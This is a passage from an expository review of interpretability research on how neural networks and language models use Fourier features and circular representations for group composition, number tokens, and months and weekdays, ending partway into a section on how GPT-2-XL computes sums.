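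If all irreps are equally strong in the encoding, those with fewer dimensions score higher. For two permutations of five objects, the one-dimensional sign irrep scores 1 and the four-dimensional standard irrep scores 0.5. For a sequence of five permutations, the scores are 1 and 0.06. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that the smaller gap with two inputs is why Chughtai and colleagues, who used only two, did not find a consistent order. The theorem requires all the scores to be different, so it doesn't predict the order of frequencies in the most studied case, modular addition with one-hot inputs, where the scores are all equal.

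The number of neurons needed to learn the task exactly also depends on the sequence length. For adding k numbers mod n, with neurons that raise their totals to the k-th power, (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊n/2⌋ neurons are enough. With n = 11, that is 30 neurons for two inputs, 480 for five and 28,160 for ten. Marchetti and colleagues proved that exponential growth is unavoidable in general for a single layer, and their 2,205 training runs followed a similar pattern. Somewhat narrower networks often found good partial solutions, but training could be unstable.

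Additional steps or layers avoid this cost, because (a + b) + (c + d) needs only sums of two numbers at a time.

| Architecture | How it composes k elements | Effect of a longer sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer of neurons | All at once | Width grows exponentially with k |
| Recurrent network | One more element at each step | Same width, about k steps |
| Several layers | Neighbouring pairs, then pairs of results | About log₂ k layers, with total neurons growing in proportion to k |

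Marchetti and colleagues constructed weights for the last two designs by combining copies of a network that composes two elements, but they did not prove that training would find these weights. One recurrent network they trained learned irreps one at a time, and its internal connections mostly linked neurons with the same irrep, as in their construction.

### Extending the dynamics to every finite group

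In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He and colleagues extended their analysis of modular addition to composing two elements of any finite group. They again used squaring neurons and small logits, but gave the two inputs separate weights and kept each neuron's weight vectors at a fixed length. They proved that, from almost any random start, each neuron ends up with a single irrep and its complex conjugate.

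The theorem also covers irreps with several dimensions. The Fourier coefficients of such an irrep form a matrix, which training reduces to rank one, meaning the product of one column and one row. The neuron then measures how far along one particular direction a group element sends one particular point. Wu and colleagues had found the same form in trained permutation networks. The output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices, which generalises the rule that the output phase is the sum of the input phases.

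New results from He and colleagues complicate the idea that smaller irreps come first. In their experiments with permutations of four objects, larger irreps ended up in more neurons, even though smaller ones can give a neuron a larger average lead. They attribute this to the random initial weights. An irrep of dimension d accounts for d² of the coordinates, so each three-dimensional irrep starts with 9 of the 24, while the one-dimensional sign irrep starts with only one. This does not contradict Marchetti and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the order in which irreps appear in a network that starts from much smaller weights.

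Learning the right features doesn't guarantee the right answers. In a second stage of training, He and colleagues fixed the features and let the size of the output grow. They proved that the loss then approaches zero if the right answer already has the highest logit for every pair of inputs. They also proved that very wide networks meet this condition for groups in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, as in addition. For other groups, the evidence is experimental.

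### Where the theorems stop

These theorems about training all assume that the network has a single layer of neurons and trains on the complete table, but their other assumptions differ.

| Work | Neurons | Loss | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | Squares | Cross-entropy, with a vanishing L2,3 penalty | Any, since the theorem concerns only the best solution |
| Li and colleagues | k-th powers | Cross-entropy, with a similar penalty | Any, for the same reason |
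| He and colleagues, modular addition | Squares | Cross-entropy | Small, with one frequency or several equally strong ones |
| Marchetti and colleagues | Polynomials of degree k | Squared error | Vanishingly small |
| He and colleagues, finite groups | Squares | Cross-entropy, approximated for small logits | Random directions, fixed length |

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for choosing among answers.

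These theorems cover networks trained on the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs, so they do not explain generalisation. They also do not explain why deeper networks, and networks with a trainable embedding, use only a few frequencies. The three-stage account of grokking combines ideas from the theory with observations of one kind of network.

Analyzing squaring neurons may also miss some real preferences. Jeong and colleagues' networks always learned the same one of the two four-dimensional irreps for permutations of five objects. Multiplying a squaring neuron's weights by each permutation's sign converts either irrep into the other, but doesn't change the neuron's contribution to the average lead, because the signs of the two inputs and the right answer multiply to 1. A theory based on the average lead therefore can't explain the preference. Wu and colleagues' explanation, that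 one irrep needs fewer neurons, relies on comparisons that ReLU neurons perform.

Fourier features also appear outside the conditions of these theorems. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, studied a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly fits a simple predictor and then gives more weight to the input directions that most affect its output. It has no layers of neurons and does not learn its features by gradient descent. On modular arithmetic it still grokked, and it learned features made of circulant blocks, the kind of matrix whose eigenvectors are Fourier modes. Mallinar and colleagues also give theoretical evidence that it uses these features to carry out the same Fourier multiplication as Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Gradient descent is therefore not necessary for learning Fourier features. *Harmonics of Learning* derives them from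 the symmetry of a network's output alone, without assuming any training method.

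## Number tokens in language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, where numbers appear as prices, dates and page numbers and only occasionally in sums. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3 models has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into pieces. The token for 347 therefore starts out as an arbitrary symbol, as numbers did in the small networks trained on addition tables. It doesn't show that 347 contains a 4 or comes before 348, so any order among the embeddings has to come from training.

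### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the DFT to GPT-2-XL's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520. GPT-2-XL is an OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They found prominent peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, where 2.5 is a harmonic of both 5 and 10. Other models trained on text had similar peaks, and GPT-2-XL also uses these periods to add numbers.

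The peaks did not appear when Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from random weights only on sums of two numbers up to 260. That network got 94.4% of unseen sums right, against 99.7% for a copy first trained on text. The smallest GPT-2 model got only 54% right from random weights, but with fixed embeddings from a text-trained model it reached 100% in all five runs. The embeddings must contain something useful that these networks did not learn from sums alone. This may not be the periodic part, because the embeddings also record roughly how large each number is.

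### Reading the value of a number

Earlier researchers using probes assumed that models store numbers along a straight line. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of numbers with two to ten digits from the activations of three models. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but at every layer, fewer than half came within 1% of the right number. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction increased the model's answer to a sum in up to 73% of cases, so the models seem to use some information about a number's size.

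Reading an exact value from a single line is hard because neighbouring numbers are close together. In base-2 logarithms, 1 and 900 are 9.8 apart, but 900 and 901 are only 0.0016 apart. Approximate size is much easier to read. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear fit to the logarithm in Mistral-7B was almost perfect for numbers in artificial examples but explained only about half the variance for numbers in research papers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that the spacing between numbers shrinks as the numbers grow, as on a logarithmic scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) points out that such a scale is nearly linear over short ranges, which would explain why linear probes work as well as they do.

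*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make in arithmetic. For example, the sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected just one digit of the answer. If a model stored values as slightly noisy positions on a line, most of its wrong answers should instead be close to the correct one.

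They then trained a separate probe for each decimal digit to map the activations to one of ten positions on a circle. Together, the probes got every digit right for 91% of unseen numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases the same method scored below 20%, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole value scored below 1%. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so digit circles are less surprising there than in Llama 3, where 347 is a single token.

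These digit circles are closely related to Fourier features. The circle for the last digit is a wave of period 10 in the number. The position on the tens-digit circle stays fixed for ten consecutive numbers and then jumps by 36 degrees, so it is a stepped version of a wave with period 100. A DFT of that stepped pattern has about 97% of its power at period 100.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 uses the circles by editing its activations while it added zero to a number. They moved the number's activations to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit. The model gave the exact intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close. A similar edit along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the model may also store the number in other ways, or may have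 copied it elsewhere before the edit.

The most accurate probes assume waves of many periods. A probe that learned a separate pattern for each number could not recognise a number left out of its training, because each number has only one embedding. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, avoided this problem by giving the probe a fixed table with a row of sines and cosines for each number from 0 to 999. The probe learns to convert embeddings and table rows to a shared set of 100 coordinates. It then chooses the number whose row best matches the embedding, which can be a number it never saw in training.

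This probe decoded unseen numbers almost perfectly in nearly all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested. It did better than probes based on a line, a logarithm or binary digits. In the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it got only 0, 4, 977 and 999 wrong. It got nothing right on random vectors or shuffled embeddings, so the probe was not creating the pattern. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers to fit the pattern, the model's error rate on sums involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that the pattern matters for arithmetic, though the test covered only four numbers.

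OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings had little of the wave pattern and the probe did poorly, but the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a language model can evidently add well without clear waves in its number embeddings.

In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models and found that their number embeddings had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, but such agreement would be very unlikely by chance. They also built a stricter probe that requires each coordinate to be a single sine wave. With it, they decoded numbers in ordinary sentences with over 90% accuracy at most layers of six models, though accuracy was lower at the first and last layers. For numbers that span several tokens, they could also decode the second-to-last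 token from the activations at the last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. The word "universal" in the title is too strong, since the study excluded models with over 30 billion parameters, and the known exception has 32 billion.

Two recent results also suggest that a wave can be readable in a model without contributing much to its answers. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) identifies a small set of directions that control a model's numerical answers. The eleven directions that best matched Fourier waves accounted for 84% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that writes numbers digit by digit. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how recent open models represent counts. A probe could read a wave of period 10 in every model, but rotating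 that wave changed at most 6 of 180 answers per model, and never to the predicted number.

### Spectral and geometric convergence

Spikes are even more widespread than readable numbers. Fu and colleagues found them in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in recurrent language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. The bare counts have spikes because people prefer round numbers, which makes the counts jump at multiples of 5 and 10. A language model could pick up this pattern just by learning which numbers are common.

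Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes spectral convergence. They use geometric convergence for the stronger property that a linear probe can read n mod T. The formula behind their theorem explains how the first can occur without the second. Sort N numbers into T classes by remainder, where T divides N. Let μ_r be the average embedding in class r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. Then

(1/T) Σ |μ_r − μ|² = (1/N²) Σ |V(jN/T)|².

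The left sum runs over the T classes and the right sum over j from 1 to T − 1. |V(k)|² is the squared strength at frequency k, summed over all the embedding's coordinates. The strength at period T and its harmonics measures how far apart the class averages are. For the twelve-entry list 1, 0, 1, 0, … and T = 2, both sides equal 0.25. If the right side is zero, all the averages coincide and a linear probe can't do better than chance.

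The formula doesn't include the spread within each class, which can hide the difference between the averages. In the earlier construction, with numbers at positions Ar + Bm, B controls that spread. With A = 5 and the numbers 0 to 999, a linear probe reads the last digit almost perfectly when B = 0.03, but its accuracy is about 11%, barely above chance, when B = 31. The spike is the same for both values of B.

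The LSTM from which a probe could not read the last digit had the same problem. Its class averages for the last digit were further apart than the transformer's, but numbers with the same last digit also varied greatly along some directions. Along the best direction for separating the classes, the ratio of between-class to within-class spread was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. A spectrum can't reveal this because it adds up the strength in all directions.

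The large pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed did not have this problem. On the same scale from chance (0) to perfect (100), eight models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters all scored above 98 for remainders mod 2, 5 and 10. The two GPT-2 models scored at chance for remainders mod 3, 7 and 9, but Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 mod 3, and DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, scored 84 mod 7 and 92 mod 9. The largest models' embeddings therefore contain more than the well-known periods of 2, 5 and 10.

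### What the text and the network contribute

Fu and colleagues retrained their transformer of about 300 million parameters to find out where the readable structure comes from. They used the same ten billion tokens of educational web pages each time, but changed either the numbers in the text or how much of the text the network could see at once. The spikes remained after every change, but the probe's score for the last digit fell after at least one.

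| Change | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

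The last row shows that the frequencies of numbers are enough to produce spikes but not readable remainders. For those, the network also needs information about which words and numbers occur together, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory for months. Words alone provide much of this information, since the network still scored 45.0 when no two numbers appeared together. It still scored 28.8 with runs of numbers from other documents, which kept their order but lost their connection to the surrounding words.

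The unaltered network scored 63.5 for remainders mod 5, well below its score for the last digit, even though the last digit determines the remainder. A circle of period 10 can produce this gap because it puts numbers with the same remainder, such as 3 and 8, on opposite sides. A linear probe can't group opposite points together while keeping the other pairs separate, so it also needs a wave of period 5 or 2.5 to read the remainder.

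The network's design mattered too. Two modern recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored almost as high as the transformer, so processing text one step at a time does not explain the LSTM's failure. A shallower LSTM did no better. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd or even.

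The optimizer, the rule that converts errors into changes to the weights, had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85.4 with an optimizer called Muon and 72.1 with AdamW, the more common choice. Mamba-2 scored 76.7 with Muon and 80.1 with AdamW. The LSTM and the transformer that scored 72.1 both used AdamW, so the optimizer can't account for the gap between them.

In the transformer, the spikes and the probe's accuracy grew smoothly together, without the sudden improvement seen in grokking. Fu and colleagues trained two of the networks further on six- and nine-digit addition. The network first trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with randomly redrawn numbers. The remainders the probe could read may not explain the difference, because random numbers would also have kept the second network from learning many other things about numbers.

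### Learning from sums alone

Training on addition alone can produce the same structure, depending on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from random weights to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. With both optimizers, the embeddings developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and probes recovered the remainders modulo those periods almost perfectly.

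Splitting the numbers turns ordinary addition into a series of modular additions. In 41,700 + 2,600 = 44,300, the last three digits are 700 and 600, which add up to 1,300, so the model has to write 300 and carry 1. Each output token is a sum mod 1,000, plus any carry from the token to its right. The periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. The model uses the same embedding table to read numbers and to score possible answers, so learning these sums shapes the embeddings directly.

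When both numbers and their sum fit in single tokens, nothing wraps around. Fu and colleagues trained networks on all of the roughly 500,000 pairs of numbers with sums up to 999. The spectra varied with the optimizer and the random initialization, and probes for remainders stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run grokked and the other never generalised. In a more direct comparison, they trained on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. Three-digit tokens led to the usual spectral spikes and to remainders that probes could read, while a tokenizer that kept most six-digit numbers whole led to neither.

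This also fits the fact that the GPT-2-XL network Zhou and colleagues trained only on sums had no spikes, since all of its numbers were single tokens. Single-token sums can still produce some periodic structure. In *Context Staircase* (2026), embeddings trained on addition first lined up in order and later separated into odd and even numbers.

### Other number bases

To test whether periods 2, 5 and 10 come from addition in general or from the decimal system, Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit sums written in different bases. Probes perfectly recovered remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, so the periods depend on the base. In base 16, however, the Fourier spikes appeared at seemingly arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

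Fu and colleagues explain the difference with the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition mod 10 splits into additions mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 splits into additions mod 3 and mod 5, but addition mod 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

This may explain why the base-16 networks did not settle on a fixed set of periods, but it can't be a general condition for learning Fourier features. The networks trained on addition mod 113 learned a few strong frequencies, even though 113 is prime and so doesn't split into coprime factors either. The base-16 networks might also add on circles, but with periods that match none of the remainders the probes tested. If so, a probe score at chance would not mean that they lack a periodic method.

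## Months, weekdays and years in language models

Language models represent the months and the weekdays as points around circles, in calendar order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found these circles with a search that did not look for any particular concept (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). A circle needs two directions, but many researchers had assumed that a language model stores each concept along a single direction.

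### Finding the circles

The search used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation of a language model as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalises using several vectors at once, so the autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many vectors that point in different directions in its plane, rather than with a few that it would have to combine for almost every point. These vectors resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the dictionary, so Engels and colleagues grouped similar vectors into clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results.

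In the smallest GPT-2 model, separate clusters showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, the directions with the second and third most variation. The first component measured how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

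Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 on whether they formed an irreducible feature, one that does not split into two independent quantities or two that never occur together. The clusters for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Most of the other high-ranking clusters had no obvious meaning, so it is unclear how common such features are.

### Moving a point on the circle

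Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 represents weekdays, months and years in circles, but it can't do calendar arithmetic. It therefore probably didn't learn the circles for that purpose, and they more likely come from its training text.

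In the two larger models, the researchers trained a probe to find the circle in the activations at the word "Monday". They then replaced Monday's point on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day. The effect disappeared after about layer 17, because by then the models had copied the information to the last word of the question. In Mistral 7B, the researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

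These interventions show that the circle is enough to determine which day or month the model takes as a question's starting point. They don't show that the model adds by rotation, and Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B does such sums in ordinary numbers instead.

Engels and colleagues also found that, in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the angle represented continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from Llama 3.1 8B by fitting a smooth loop through the weekdays and moving the activation along it. The model's probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas moving the activation in a straight line across the loop made probability jump between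 days that are not adjacent. Distances along the loop also matched distances between the model's output probabilities, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months.

Gupta and colleagues, who concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states, explained both results differently. Wurgaft and colleagues had changed layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where a smooth change in the activation almost automatically produces a smooth change in the answer. The same movement at layer 2 had little effect near each weekday and a sudden effect between weekdays. Clock times shifted the weekdays around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the train time the model predicted by about a minute at most, while an equally large push in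 a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

### From word counts to waves

Karkada and colleagues explain the circles from how often words occur near one another. Their proofs concern word embedding models such as word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector. The argument starts with a table of associations. Let P(i) be the overall frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. The entry for the two words is

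M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))).

If the words are unrelated, P(i, j) equals P(i)P(j) and the entry is 0. If they occur together three times as often as unrelated words would, the entry is 1. All entries lie between −2 and 2.

Word2vec gives similar vectors to words that occur together. Karkada and other researchers showed in 2025 that this is nearly the same as choosing vectors whose dot products (the sums of the products of matching coordinates) reproduce the co-occurrence table as closely as possible. The best vectors are built from the table's leading eigenvectors. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one of these eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

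In Wikipedia, January co-occurs with February about as strongly as November does with December. The strength depends mainly on how far apart two months are in the year, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. It makes the months' block of the co-occurrence matrix approximately circulant, so the block's eigenvectors are close to Fourier modes.

Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and let C(d) be the association between months d apart. For each frequency k from 1 to 5, month m then has the pair of coordinates

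√(λ(k)/6) · (cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12)), where λ(k) = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

and d runs from 0 to 11. Frequency 6 adds a single coordinate that alternates between positive and negative.

Each pair of coordinates places the months on a circle, and λ(k) determines its radius. Low frequencies have the largest circles because associations between months fade gradually with distance. At frequency 1, the cosine is close to 1 for the nearest months, so their strong associations add up. At frequency 6, the cosine changes sign every month, so neighbouring terms largely cancel.

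Karkada and colleagues found that the associations fade roughly exponentially, which gives a formula for the radii. If a large number of evenly spaced words cover a cycle of length 2, and associations fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) over a distance σ, the radius at frequency k is proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²)).

At high frequencies, the radius of the kth circle shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. With only twelve months, if the association between two months halved with every two months of separation, the second circle's radius would be 59% of the first's, and the third's would be 43%.

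### The first circle and its overtones

When researchers plot the two strongest directions, they see the frequency-1 circle, which has the months in calendar order.

The months go round the frequency-2 circle twice a year, so January and July share a point, and April and October share the opposite point. The circle's first coordinate is usually the third-strongest direction overall, so in a three-dimensional plot the months go round once while rising and falling twice, tracing the rim of a saddle. Researchers call this shape a Pringle, after the crisp. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B also bend in a third dimension, which the two-dimensional plots by Engels and colleagues did not show.

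At frequency 3, the months go round the circle three times, so January, May and September share a point. Higher frequencies make finer distinctions, such as between odd and even months. When all frequencies are included, the dot product of two months' vectors equals their association in the table, apart from a constant.

### Years on a rippled curve

Years don't wrap around, so their table is not circulant even if each entry depends only on the gap between two years. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for associations that fade exponentially with the gap. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest makes between half a cycle and one cycle over the whole range, and the next makes slightly more than one. Plotted against each other, these two waves form an open horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples.

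A linear probe can still recover years that lie along such a curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that the probe's squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r when it uses the r strongest directions. This helps explain why earlier researchers could read dates from language models without looking for circles or ripples.

Modell and colleagues studied the curve for 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, using the cluster that Engels and colleagues had found. The years lay along it in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in the logarithm of (2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out. On this scale, 1989 and 1999 are more than four times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. The uneven spacing means that associations between years don't depend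 only on the gap between them, so the symmetry is only approximate here.

Modell and colleagues also prove a more general result about distance. If the similarity between nearby points on a curve depends only on how far apart the corresponding values are, then length along the curve is proportional to the distance between those values. In an OpenAI text-embedding model, path lengths between dates of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. Unlike this result, the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts which waves appear and how strong they are.

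### Testing the predictions

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on word vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. If two coordinates are waves of different frequencies, plotting one against the other should give a looping figure called a Lissajous curve. The researchers used the word counts to estimate how quickly associations fade, then used the formulas to predict the curves. The years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years have unusual associations. When the researchers treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

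Activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, formed similar shapes for months and years. The theory usually predicted the wrong overall size for the waves, even for the word vectors, but it predicted their frequencies and relative sizes correctly.

Storan and colleagues measured how closely the months matched the prediction in a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average association at each distance between months explained 87% of the variation in the month table. Perfect symmetry would make the two eigenvalues of each circle equal. They were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second, while the predicted steps were 30 and 60 degrees. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction,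 compared with 0.35 when the month names were shuffled.

### Deleting the evidence about months

Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle in the right order without the associations between months, even though the theory seems to imply that the circle comes from them. They set all of these associations to zero, as if the months were unrelated, and computed new word vectors with 1,000 coordinates for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The dot products of the new month vectors even came close to the deleted associations.

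Words other than month names also carry information about the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. If every seasonal word peaks at some time of year and becomes less common away from that peak, the association between any two of them depends on the time between their peaks. The associations among all seasonal words then form one large circulant table, whose leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words. Deleting the co-occurrences between months changes only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors hardly change.

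In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The error fell as the number of seasonal words increased.

This recovery depends on the vectors having far fewer coordinates than there are words. The vectors could reproduce every entry in the table if they had enough coordinates, including the zeros that replaced the month associations. With only 1,000, they retain the broad patterns that many words share.

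*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of compression in a different kind of network. The researchers trained an autoencoder to record, in a much shorter list of numbers, which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they usually occur with. This helps because "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly output "Christmas". As the researchers allowed longer lists, each month got its own direction and the circle disappeared.

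Prieto and colleagues contrast this circle with the ones in networks trained on modular addition. In an addition table, every number is paired equally often with every other number, so there are no associations to copy. Those networks form circles because their computation requires the sine and cosine of each number. One such network still got 94% of its answers right when the researchers kept only the sine and cosine directions in its embedding, but only 3% when they removed just those directions. The same shape can arise from the statistics of the inputs or from the computation a task requires. GPT-2's circles appear to come from the statistics of its inputs, since it can't do calendar sums.

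### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries and tested the extension. In the extended theory, if a group of transformations leaves the table of associations unchanged, the group's irreducible representations replace the Fourier modes.

The second test, after the months, used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Its symmetry group consists of transpositions, which shift every note of a chord by the same interval, and inversions, which turn the intervals upside down and so exchange major and minor. The order in which these are applied matters. If neither changes the associations between chords, the table of associations has only 19 independent entries. Those 19 numbers explained 82.2% of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. Assuming transposition symmetry alone required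 26 numbers and explained only slightly more, 83.0%.

The strongest plane in the chord vectors had frequency 5, so each semitone turns a chord through 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones and turns it through 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. Neighbours on this circle are therefore a fifth apart, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths. This plane is the strongest because chords a fifth apart often occur together in Bach, while chords a semitone apart rarely do. In this plane, the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.98 per chord, against 0.40 for shuffled chords. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, had the same structure, with a similarity of 0.91.

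The third test concerned stars and constellations. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that language models arrange 188 of them on a sphere. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the counterparts of Fourier modes on a sphere. The three simplest harmonics give each object's position on the sphere. Five more complicated ones come next, much as the second circle follows the first in the representation of months.

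Storan and colleagues found this order in five of the seven models they examined. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the similarity to the predicted sphere was 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects. For the next five harmonics, the similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.17 after shuffling.

The evidence that this structure comes from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which associations were significantly related to positions in the sky. Word vectors from those four books, which total 131,000 words, had a similarity of 0.55 to the sphere, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Choosing the books this way favours the theory, although it does not guarantee a sphere. The Wikipedia sample, about 130 times as long, showed no such relation, because names of stars and constellations usually mean something else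 there. In simulations, matching the language model took roughly 32 to 64 times as much text as the four books contain.

### What context changes

The proofs apply to word vectors, which do not change with context. The evidence for language models is that their activations form the predicted shapes. Karkada and colleagues deleted the month associations only from the table used to compute their word vectors, so their experiment does not show what a language model would learn from text without those associations.

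"May" is both a month and a common verb, and in word vectors it lies away from the circle of months unless researchers separate the two uses. Storan and colleagues kept only 3,129 of the 19,115 occurrences of "May", which raised the average similarity for the months from 0.90 to 0.96. A language model changes its representation of a word to fit the sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" on its own stayed out of place in every layer, but in the sentence "The month of the year is May" it moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers.

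The way a model splits text can add other patterns. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar although these years are a century apart. A theory based only on the gap between years does not predict this similarity.

Gupta and colleagues measured how context affects the representations of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, using about 33,000 short excerpts from web pages. The points for a single weekday had a spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, not much less than the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters, because the preceding words had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

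## How language models compute sums

Zhou and colleagues looked for periodic features in the calculation itself, because a language model could represent number tokens with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 without using those features to calculate. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93", and followed the answer through the model's 48 layers.

### Rough size and remainder

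Applying a model's output weights to the activations at an earlier layer shows which answer the model would give if it stopped there. For GPT-2-XL, the answers between layers 20 and 30 are rarely the exact sum but often within 10 of it.

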